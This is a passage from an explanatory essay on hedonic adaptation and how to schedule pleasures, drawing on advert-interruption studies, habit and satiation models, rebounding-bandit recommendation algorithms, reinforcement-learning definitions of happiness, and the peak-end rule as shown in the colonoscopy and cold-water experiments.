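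Interruptions helped only when enjoyment would otherwise have faded. In an earlier test of the two Bollywood dance scenes, people's enjoyment dropped quickly during one and barely changed during the other, which was faster and more dynamic. Adverts improved only the scene that people tired of. Nelson and colleagues suggest that older viewers preferred the cartoon uninterrupted because they adapt more slowly, but the evidence for a difference between the age groups was weak.

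Several of the differences were only just statistically significant, and one team ran all six studies, so the true effects may be smaller. People rated the programmes, mostly after they had ended, and did not rate the adverts minute by minute. These ratings don't measure total pleasure, because an advert can make a sitcom slightly funnier and still lower the pleasure of the whole evening.

A person who always chooses the most enjoyable next minute would never take these breaks. Nelson and colleagues point out that at any given moment the sitcom is more enjoyable than the advert, even if watching the advert would make the rest of the sitcom more enjoyable. Viewers also have little chance to learn this from experience, since hardly anyone watches the same episode both with and without adverts.

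### Adding up six periods

The baseline model from the first section can show what someone who maximises cumulative pleasure should do. This is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement. With full adaptation, a stimulus *x* moves the baseline *b* by a fraction *a* of the gap between them:

new b − b = a(x − b)

The part in brackets is the pleasure in that period, so each period's pleasure equals the rise in the baseline divided by *a*. When we add up several periods, the baselines in between cancel out:

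cumulative pleasure = (final baseline − starting baseline) / a

The total therefore depends only on where the baseline starts and ends. A pause makes the next stimulus more enjoyable because it lowers the baseline, but the displeasure during the pause cancels the gain. Take six periods with *a* = 0.5, a starting baseline of 0 and a maximum stimulus of 10:

| Period | Pleasure with a constant stimulus of 10 | Pleasure when the stimulus alternates between 10 and 0 |
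|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | −5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | −6.25 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 6.88 |
| 6 | 0.31 | −6.56 |
| Total | 19.7 | 6.6 |
| Total if displeasure doesn't count | 19.7 | 24.4 |

Constant stimulation leaves the baseline at 9.84 and alternation leaves it at 3.28. Dividing by 0.5 gives totals of 19.7 and 6.6. Starting the alternation with a pause and ending with a stimulus raises its total to 13.1, which is still below that of constant stimulation. With a maximum stimulus of 10, no schedule can raise the baseline further than constant stimulation does, so the maximiser should never pause.

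Leaving displeasure out of the total reverses the conclusion, because alternation then has the higher total, 24.4 to 19.7. A company would make this mistake if it asked customers about their enjoyment only while they were using its product.

Deprivation before the counting starts also raises the total. Suppose a person is already used to a stimulus of 10, so six more periods of it would give no pleasure. If they first go without for three periods, their baseline falls to 1.25, and the same six periods then give 17.2. But the three periods of deprivation cause 17.5 of displeasure, so the total rises only if those periods are left out.

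Under the formula, if the person in the table gives up the stimulus after six periods and waits for the baseline to sink back to 0, the later displeasure cancels all the earlier pleasure. Even if they never stop, a constant stimulus of 10 can't bring the total above 20. With full adaptation, cumulative pleasure keeps growing only while the baseline keeps rising, which requires a stimulus that keeps rising too. A maximiser with no limit on the stimulus would therefore have to keep increasing it, and scheduling pauses would not help.

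Partial adaptation changes this, because a share 1 − *k* of the pleasure of every stimulus lasts, which adds (1 − *k*) times the sum of all the stimuli to the total. With half adaptation, six periods of constant stimulation give 39.8 and alternation gives 18.3. Even if displeasure doesn't count, alternation gives 27.2, which is still less than 39.8 because each pause gives up pleasure that would not have faded.

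Timing matters more if the supply is limited. With full adaptation and enough for only three periods at 10, using it in the first three periods gives a total of 2.2, and saving it for the last three gives 17.5. Most of that difference is because the count ends before the low that would follow the last three periods. However, people do seem to like rising sequences. Gershman cites experiments in which people preferred payments that increased over time, even when the total was smaller.

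### Habits and appetites

The baseline model assumes that going without hurts. That is reasonable for someone used to a large salary or three coffees a day, but a person who had pizza for lunch doesn't suffer because there is none at dinner. Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, treat these as two separate processes, habit formation and satiation, and build a model that combines them. (They call habit formation "habituation", although it is closer to a shifting baseline.)

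In their habit model, pleasure depends on how far consumption exceeds a habitual level, which moves towards whatever the person has been consuming. If pleasure is proportional to that difference, this is the baseline model with full adaptation. In their satiation model, recent consumption leaves a level of satiation that fades with time. A new helping raises that level, and gives less pleasure the higher it already is. Someone who eats nothing gets no pleasure but no displeasure either, and their appetite recovers.

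Suppose a person has one unit of something today, and half of its effect carries over to tomorrow. In Baucells and Sarin's examples, the value of a gain is its square root, and a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. One unit is worth 1 to someone who has never had it. Tomorrow it is worth:

| Model | Going without | Having one unit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiation only | 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
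| Habit only | −1.59 | 0.71 | 2.30 |
| Both | −0.71 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

In the habit model, the second unit gives less pleasure than the first, yet the person would pay more than twice as much for it because they are also paying to avoid feeling deprived. Judging pleasure by willingness to pay would therefore wrongly suggest that it had grown. Avoiding deprivation is an ordinary reason to pay, but to an observer it looks as if wanting has separated from liking.

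Whether to space out a pleasure depends on whether satiation or habit formation is stronger. In one of Baucells and Sarin's examples, a consumer chooses between two goods in each of ten periods. One is more enjoyable, but the pleasure it gives changes with use, while the other always gives the same pleasure. If the better good only forms a habit, the best plan is to choose it every time. If it only satiates, the best plan is to alternate until the last two periods. If it does both, the best plan is to alternate at first and choose only the better good from the seventh period on. The journal version, *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habit Formation* (2010), describes this as a trade-off between seeking variety and maintaining acquired habits.

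With three equally good options, a small change in the strength of habit changes how many the consumer should use. If the habitual level moves 1 per cent of the way towards consumption in each period, the consumer should rotate all three. At 5 per cent they should choose any two, and at 10 per cent they should stick to one, because each additional habit gives them another thing to miss when they go without it.

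Choosing the most enjoyable good in each period lowers total pleasure in these examples, but not by much. A consumer who does this picks the better good all ten times and gets a total of 3.91, compared with 4.16 under the best plan. In the best plan, the consumer picks the other good in the second period, which gives 0.29 instead of 0.42, so that the better good gives 0.54 instead of 0.39 in the third. Alternating between the goods until the last two periods gives 4.12 and requires no calculation.

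A schedule can alternate between pleasures and still escalate. When Baucells and Sarin let the consumer decide how to divide 100 units between two equally good options, the best plan switched between them every period but raised the amount from 3.8 in the first period to 19.3 in the last. Switching limited satiation, while the growing amounts kept consumption above the level the consumer was used to.

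### Algorithms that wait for boredom to pass

Computer scientists have studied the same scheduling problem for music and video recommendations. They usually treat it as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses between options and learns how rewarding each one is. In the classic version, an option's average reward never changes, so the algorithm should find the best option and stay with it. That assumption fails for music, because listeners soon tire of even a favourite song if it plays all day.

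In *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020) model options whose payoff falls with use and recovers with rest. Suppose a favourite song is worth 87 points when fresh and another song is worth 80. Each play of the favourite lowers its value by 4 points in the next slot, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. Playing it four times in a row gives 87, 83, 81 and 80, or 331 in total. Playing the other song third gives 87, 83, 80 and 84, or 334. An algorithm that always picks the best next song would miss the better playlist, because in the third slot the favourite is still worth 81 and the other song only 80.

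Leqi and colleagues prove that when all the options are equally enjoyable, and the pleasure from each fades and recovers at the same rate, rotating them in a fixed order gives the largest total pleasure. Choosing the most enjoyable option each time produces this rotation, so nobody has to plan ahead. When the options differ, finding the best long sequence can require an enormous amount of computation, but planning a limited number of steps at a time comes reasonably close to the best total.

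The options can include recommending nothing, which has a value of zero, so we can also ask when an empty pause is worthwhile. Suppose an activity is worth 10 when fresh and its satiation halves each period. If constant use would reduce it to 7, doing it every other period restores it to 9, but the average over all periods is 4.5, which is worse than 7. If constant use would reduce it to 2, alternation restores it to about 7.3, and the average of 3.7 is better than 2. The two schedules are equal when constant use would reduce the activity to 4, so a pause as long as the activity itself is worthwhile only if the pleasure would otherwise drop by more than 60 per cent. A 20-second break in a three-minute massage takes up far less of the time, so a much smaller recovery justifies it. Playing another song of nearly the same quality, instead of pausing, sacrifices even less pleasure.

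In other, simpler bandit models, an option's payoff depends only on the time since it was last used. In *Recovering Bandits* (2019), the algorithm has to learn how each option recovers. *Offline Planning and Online Learning under Recovering Rewards* (2021) assumes that a longer rest never lowers the next payoff. These assumptions are sensible for songs, but the models add up only the payoffs of the chosen options and subtract nothing for the unhappiness of going without an option. Participants in the British chatbot trial were sadder each week when their conversations ended, and a scheduling algorithm that recorded only their enjoyment of the conversations would not detect that sadness.

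Spacing out a pleasure increases the total when liking fades a lot and recovers quickly, when something almost as good can fill the gap, and when the person doesn't suffer in the meantime. Most foods and songs meet these conditions, but cocaine and a high income don't.

### Pleasure as surprise

Some theories hold that pleasure comes from prediction errors, such as the surprise of a win on a slot machine. Robb Rutledge and colleagues tested this in 2014. They had people choose between guaranteed amounts and gambles, and asked them every few rounds how happy they were at that moment. They repeated the test with 18,420 users of a smartphone app, according to Rutledge Lab's *An equation to predict happiness*. FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* lists a successful replication by another team in 2021.

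Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define happiness as a prediction error in agents that learn from rewards. They leave open whether such agents feel anything. On their definition, an agent's happiness at each step is the reward it has just received, plus its new estimate of future rewards, minus its old estimate. In one example, Mary gets a free drink on a plane and then hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a pleasant surprise, but her expectations for the future collapse, so overall she is unhappy.

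An agent that knows its environment perfectly has an average happiness of zero, because good and bad luck cancel out. If the environment also involves no chance, happiness is zero at every step, however large the rewards. The same reasoning applies to the baseline model, because moving the baseline towards each new stimulus is a simple way of learning what to expect.

Lowering expectations then seems to increase happiness. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. The correct estimate of all its future rewards is 10, and its happiness is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. If its estimate were stuck at 5, its happiness would be 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = 0.5 at every step. But the agent could never correct its estimate, and Daswani and Leike point out that an agent this pessimistic about everything would not act sensibly.

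Pessimism can also stop an agent from finding anything good. In another of their examples, one option always gives a reward of 0, while the other gives -1 at first and then 2 at every step. A slightly pessimistic agent never tries the second option and stays at zero. A slightly optimistic agent tries it and has one unhappy step, then many happy ones until it has learned what to expect.

Human happiness seems to depend on more than surprise. Daswani and Leike report the weights that Rutledge and colleagues estimated: 0.52 for a certain reward, 0.35 for the average value of a gamble and 0.8 for the prediction error when the gamble is settled. Take a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 20 points. Anticipation adds 3.5 to happiness, and the outcome then adds or subtracts 8, so on average the gamble adds 3.5. A certain 10 points adds 5.2 without any surprise. If someone wrongly thought the gamble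 was worth only 6, they would enjoy the anticipation less but the outcome more, and the average would be 5.3. On these weights, low expectations still increase average happiness, but the loss of anticipation cancels nearly half of the gain from better surprises.

The app data are also poor evidence that surprise matters more than reward. Daswani and Leike's definition predicted people's ratings with an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.59 for a model that added up recent rewards. The average reward in the app was close to zero, so a reward and a surprise were nearly the same thing.

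In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) separated the effects of reward and learning on happiness. Their 75 participants repeatedly bet on one of two racing cars. They could see the prize for each car but had to learn which one was more likely to win. Their choices depended on both the prize and the chance of winning, but their happiness depended more on how surprising the win or loss was than on how many points they gained relative to what they expected. If this holds outside the laboratory, chasing bigger prizes may do little for how people feel.

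Expectations that rise with good fortune may be useful even though they reduce pleasure. In *The pursuit of happiness*, simulated agents that compared each reward with an adapting expectation learned faster and coped better when their surroundings changed.

### Relief after going without

Relief is the pleasure of something bad ending or failing to happen. *Relief as a Reward*, a brain-scanning study, measured how people responded to a signal that they were safe from pain. Pessimistic participants felt more relief than optimistic ones, and only the pessimists showed increased activity in the nucleus accumbens, as we would expect from a prediction error. But they may also have felt worse while waiting for the signal, so their greater relief doesn't mean they were better off overall.

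The same doubt applies to depriving people of something so that they will enjoy it more later. In the six-period illustration, three periods of deprivation reduced the total by 17.5, and the renewed pleasure added back 17.2. A longer period of enjoyment would bring the gain closer to 17.5 but never above it. If displeasure counts 2.25 times as much as pleasure, as in Baucells and Sarin's examples, the loss from deprivation is about 39, far more than the later gain.

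Deprivation can raise the peak of pleasure while lowering the total. Baucells and Sarin consider a consumer who has 100 units and wants the highest peak. Consuming everything at once gives a peak of 10. Consuming 26 units, going without for four periods and then consuming the other 74 gives a peak of 12, because the first helping creates a habit and the wait turns it into a craving. But the craving is unpleasant, and the total over all six periods falls from 10 to about 6.4. Baucells and Sarin suggest that a promotional stay in a luxury resort works like the first helping. It leaves the customer with a craving that the hotel can then charge to relieve.

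Opponent-process theory offers a better case for seeking pleasure through relief, because as parachutists gain experience, their fear shrinks and their elation after a jump grows. With enough practice, the elation could outweigh the fear. But the theory also predicts that the more often people use a drug, the more miserable they will be without it.

People can sometimes benefit from scarcity without being deprived of anything. *Combatting hedonic adaptation* (2015) describes an experiment that changed only how much time students felt they had left to enjoy college life, and treats the results as suggestive evidence that scarcity is a better route to happiness than abundance. It also argues that temporarily giving up a pleasure should renew enjoyment of it, but notes that no earlier study had tested this directly.

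Relief is therefore a weak justification for depriving other people. Someone who skips lunch before a feast can feel how hungry they are and eat a sandwich if the wait becomes too unpleasant. Someone who withholds food from another person can see how much that person enjoys the meal but has to guess how bad the hunger was. Even a small treat in the meantime might not help, because if deprivation is like the noise of the vacuum cleaner, a short break would make the rest harder to bear.

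## Momentary, remembered and evaluated happiness: the colonoscopy and cold-water studies

People judge a past experience, such as a holiday, from memory rather than from a running total of their pleasure, and they use the same memory to decide whether to repeat it. The schedule with the largest cumulative pleasure may therefore not be the one they would choose again.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish several things that economists and philosophers have called utility. Instant utility is how good or bad a moment feels, as the person reports it at the time. Total utility is the value of a whole experience, calculated from the instant utility of its moments. Remembered utility is how good or bad the person later judges the experience to have been. Predicted utility is how good or bad they expect it to be, and decision utility is the weight an outcome has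 in their choices.

In one example, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is as likely to use that toaster as the other. An economist who observed only his choices would conclude that the shocks didn't bother him. Life evaluation is different again, because it can include things that are neither pleasures nor memories of pleasure.

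### Choosing the longer pain

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested whether memory can lead people to choose extra pain. In a short trial, 32 male students each held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In a long trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then for another 30 while the researchers secretly warmed the water to about 15°C, which most students still found painful. Half did the long trial first. The students then chose which trial to repeat.

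The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more, yet 22 of the 32 students chose it. During both trials they had used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points as the water warmed, 17 chose the long trial, compared with five of the other 11. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

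The students did not enjoy the warmer water, and they felt more relief after the short trial. Most of them knew which trial had lasted longer but ignored duration when choosing. Kahneman and colleagues call choosing the longer trial a mistake, and doubt that anyone would have turned down a dry towel after 60 seconds. People who see two such patterns of pain described side by side almost always pick the shorter one.

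The researchers explain the choice with the peak-end rule, which predicts remembered utility by averaging the most intense moment and the last one. Among the 21 students whose discomfort fell, the average rating was 8.5 at 60 seconds and 4.4 at 90. If discomfort peaked at 8.5, the short trial scores 8.5 and the long one about 6.5. A related finding, duration neglect, is that the length of an experience has little effect on how people remember it. Shizgal's rats similarly became indifferent to how long a train of current lasted.

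Duration neglect can produce such choices even if the peak-end rule is wrong. In another experiment, people preferred to repeat ten seconds of unpleasant noise followed by four quieter seconds rather than the ten seconds alone. The peak-end rule predicts this, but people would have the same preference if they judged the noise by its average unpleasantness, because the quieter ending lowers the average.

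### The colonoscopy studies

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, studied 154 patients having colonoscopies and 133 having shock-wave treatment for kidney stones. The colonoscopy patients rated their pain every minute and later judged the total. Their average pain at the worst and final moments correlated 0.67 with that judgment, while the length of the procedure, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes, correlated only 0.03. Doctors' answers about whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic also hardly depended on how long the procedure had lasted.

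Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then tried to improve patients' memories of the procedure in a randomised trial with 682 people. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the tube resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but usually less painful than what came before. The doctor learned the patient's group from a sealed envelope opened only when the final stage began, so it could not affect how the doctor carried out the earlier part. Nobody told the patients which group they were in.

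| | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain, 0 to 10 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average length | 27 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Remembered discomfort, 0 to 10 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The effect on memory was reliable but small. The difference in return rates could easily have been due to chance, and became statistically significant only when the researchers adjusted for patients' previous colonoscopies, their reasons for having this one and what the doctor found.

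Patients' average pain correlated more strongly with their memories (0.56) than their worst pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33) did. Redelmeier and colleagues did not report a correlation for the worst and final pain combined, which might have predicted memories as well as the average did. Duration again made little difference. Most patients had painkillers or sedatives, which could have affected their memories, but duration had no more effect on the memories of those who had none.

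### How well the rule holds

In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end measure and people's later judgments (margin of error 0.49 to 0.66). Duration had almost no effect. But the average of the whole experience predicted those judgments about as well as the peak and end did. An experience with a high peak and a good ending usually has a high average too, so the peak-end measure can predict judgments well even if people don't base them on the peak and end.

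The peak-end rule also seems to work for some pleasures. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin describe an experiment in which people watched short films, some of them pleasant, such as views of a coral reef. Each film had a version of about 45 seconds and one of about two minutes. For the pleasant films, the peak-end average correlated at 0.77 with people's overall ratings, and film length added almost nothing to the prediction of those ratings.

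Gifts are an exception to the peak-end rule. If people remember pleasures by their peak and end, a wonderful present followed by a mediocre one should please them less than the wonderful present alone. An earlier study found this effect, but *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (Mah and Bernstein, 2019) reports no such effect in three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97.

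Results from everyday life are mixed. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, compared 1,889 people's reports of their well-being during a period with their later judgments of it. Peaks and endings had extra influence, but how much depended on the wording of the question. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research in which people judging an ordinary day largely ignored how it ended. How they felt on average, weighted by the length of each activity, best predicted their judgment. The paper also cites evidence that peaks and endings lose influence after three to seven weeks, as people rely more on what they know about such events in general.

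Duration neglect is therefore better established than the peak-end rule, at least for short and intense experiences.

### When moments can be added up

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) illustrate adding up moments with a course of painful daily injections. If nine injections are worse than seven by exactly the pain of two injections, the suffering is a sum. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin set out three conditions under which this works for experiences in general:

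- Adding a neutral stretch, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, leaves the total unchanged.
- Making a moment better never makes the total worse.
- Replacing one stretch with a better one improves the whole, whatever comes before or after.

They prove that, given some technical assumptions, anyone who accepts these conditions must rank experiences by a sum over time. But the ratings may have to be rescaled before they are summed, because a rating of 8 need not be twice as good as a rating of 4. If it is three times as good, one minute at 8 is worth three minutes at 4. The ratings can be summed directly only under a further condition, that raising two experiences by the same number of points for the same length of time never changes which is better.

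In such a sum, duration counts fully and order doesn't matter. Suppose a drug gives ten minutes of pleasure at +8 and then three hours of mild misery at −1. The total is 80 minus 180, or −100, but a user who remembers mainly the high may think the drug was worth taking. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin suspect that duration neglect helps explain why some addicts do not regret their addiction.

One objection is that people may use the scale differently at different times. For example, a better holiday may change what they rate as a nine. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin concede that the scale probably doesn't stay constant between infancy and adulthood. However, doctors' and patients' ratings of the overall discomfort of a colonoscopy correlated at 0.67, so people seem to use roughly similar scales for the same kind of pain. This correlation is weaker evidence that people can compare a minute of pain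 with a minute of music.

The best way to spend an afternoon depends on the morning, which seems to cast doubt on the condition about replacing stretches. A strenuous walk is more appealing after hours at a computer than after a game of tennis. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin answer that the tired tennis player will rate the walk lower, so the ratings already include the effect of the morning.

This answer works less well for the shape of a life. Imagine two lives containing the same moments in opposite orders, so that one improves from misery to happiness and the other declines. Their sums are equal, but many people would prefer the life that improves. They must care about something besides the sum, unless they are assuming that hope makes the early years of the improving life feel better, in which case the two lives no longer contain the same moments. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility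 to Experienced Utility*, argues that the conditions about order and about separate stretches may need rethinking for philosophical reasons of this kind. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin apply their theory only where people have already decided that feelings are a relevant way to judge an outcome.

### Two evenings

Here are two invented evenings with ten moments each, rated from 0 to 10:

| | Ratings | Sum | Average | Peak-end average |
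|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady evening | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| Staged evening | 2, 2, 2, 2, 9, 2, 2, 2, 2, 8 | 33 | 3.3 | 8.5 |

Someone who maximises the sum of momentary pleasure chooses the steady evening. Someone who maximises remembered pleasure also chooses it if memory follows the average, but chooses the staged evening if memory follows the peak-end rule. The meta-analysis doesn't settle which of the two memory is likely to follow.

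If the steady evening ends with a pleasant walk home rated 5, the sum rises to 65 but the peak-end average falls to 5.5. A person who wanted only the best memory would skip the walk. They could also cut the eight dull moments from the staged evening, or make them duller, without changing its peak-end average.

The ratings don't determine which evening would raise a person's life evaluation more. If the peak of the staged evening was singing in public for the first time, a shy person might count it among the best things they did that year.

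### Which happiness should count?

The case for momentary happiness is that pain hurts whether or not anyone remembers it. The man with the toasters is worse off for his shocks, even though he will never complain about them. People also predict their feelings badly, and underestimate how far they will adapt to changes. Partly for this reason, Kahneman and Sugden (2005) explore whether governments should assess policies by people's experiences rather than their preferences.

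Remembered happiness matters because people can learn only from what they remember. Redelmeier and colleagues cite research in which about 20 per cent of women who refused a mammogram gave the pain of an earlier one as their only reason. Remembering can also be pleasant or unpleasant in itself, as when someone shows friends the slides of a safari. These later moments count towards total momentary pleasure, so even a person who wants to maximise that total should sometimes accept a worse hour for a better memory.

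Broome (1996) examines whether doctors should make that trade for their patients in *More pain or less?*. Kahneman and colleagues expected that few patients would agree beforehand to extra pain just to improve a memory, but that most who had experienced both versions of a procedure would choose the longer one. Armitage (2025) argues in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak-End Rule* that a doctor who prolongs a painful procedure without saying so denies patients an informed choice. Telling them might weaken the effect, but the colonoscopy trial did not test this. Armitage also says the longer colonoscopy significantly increased return rates, which overstates the trial's results. Doctors can avoid the dilemma by being especially gentle at the end, as Redelmeier and colleagues recommend, if this adds no pain.

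Life evaluation can include things that momentary and remembered happiness leave out. A woman who nurses her dying father may have few pleasant moments and no fond memories of those months, yet be certain that she spent them well. A government that measured only feelings might conclude that lottery money had done the Swedish winners little good, even though it left them more satisfied with their lives.

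### Does a different target stop escalation?

A person who maximises the sum of momentary pleasure has a reason to fill every moment with pleasure. If adaptation is complete, the stimulus must also keep rising to keep producing pleasure, as the six-period example showed.

Maximising remembered pleasure takes much less stimulation than maximising pleasure at every moment, because only a few moments in each experience need to be intense. The time between them lets the person recover. But one peak can become the standard for the next. Suppose a host wants every party to beat guests' expectations by 10 points, and expectations move halfway towards each party's peak. The peaks must then rise without limit, to 10, 15, 20 and so on. If half of the expectation fades before the next party, the peaks level off at 15. So only the peaks escalate, and long enough gaps between them can stop this.

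UX Tigers, a website on product design, describes a similar problem, warning that if an app celebrates every trivial click, users stop noticing the celebrations. It also warns against neglecting everything between the peaks, since a product that annoys people daily keeps giving them new bad memories.

With drugs, maximising remembered pleasure could be more dangerous than maximising the sum of momentary pleasure. It would favour intense highs with long gaps between them, because the dull or miserable hours in the gaps would hardly affect the memory. Similar intermittent access strengthened rats' motivation for cocaine, so a person who took drugs this way might gain a few wonderful memories but also a stronger craving.

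Life evaluation can encourage escalation when people compare themselves with others, for example by whether they have as many bathrooms as their neighbours. The lottery results suggest that someone maximising life evaluation would also want more money even though the benefit of the first prize had not faded.

Without any stimulation, people can also raise their life evaluation by lowering their standards, as Brickman and Campbell recommended, or by deceiving themselves. This stops escalation, but it can prevent useful change. A tenant who decides that every flat is damp may be more content, and will be less likely to ask the landlord to repair the roof.
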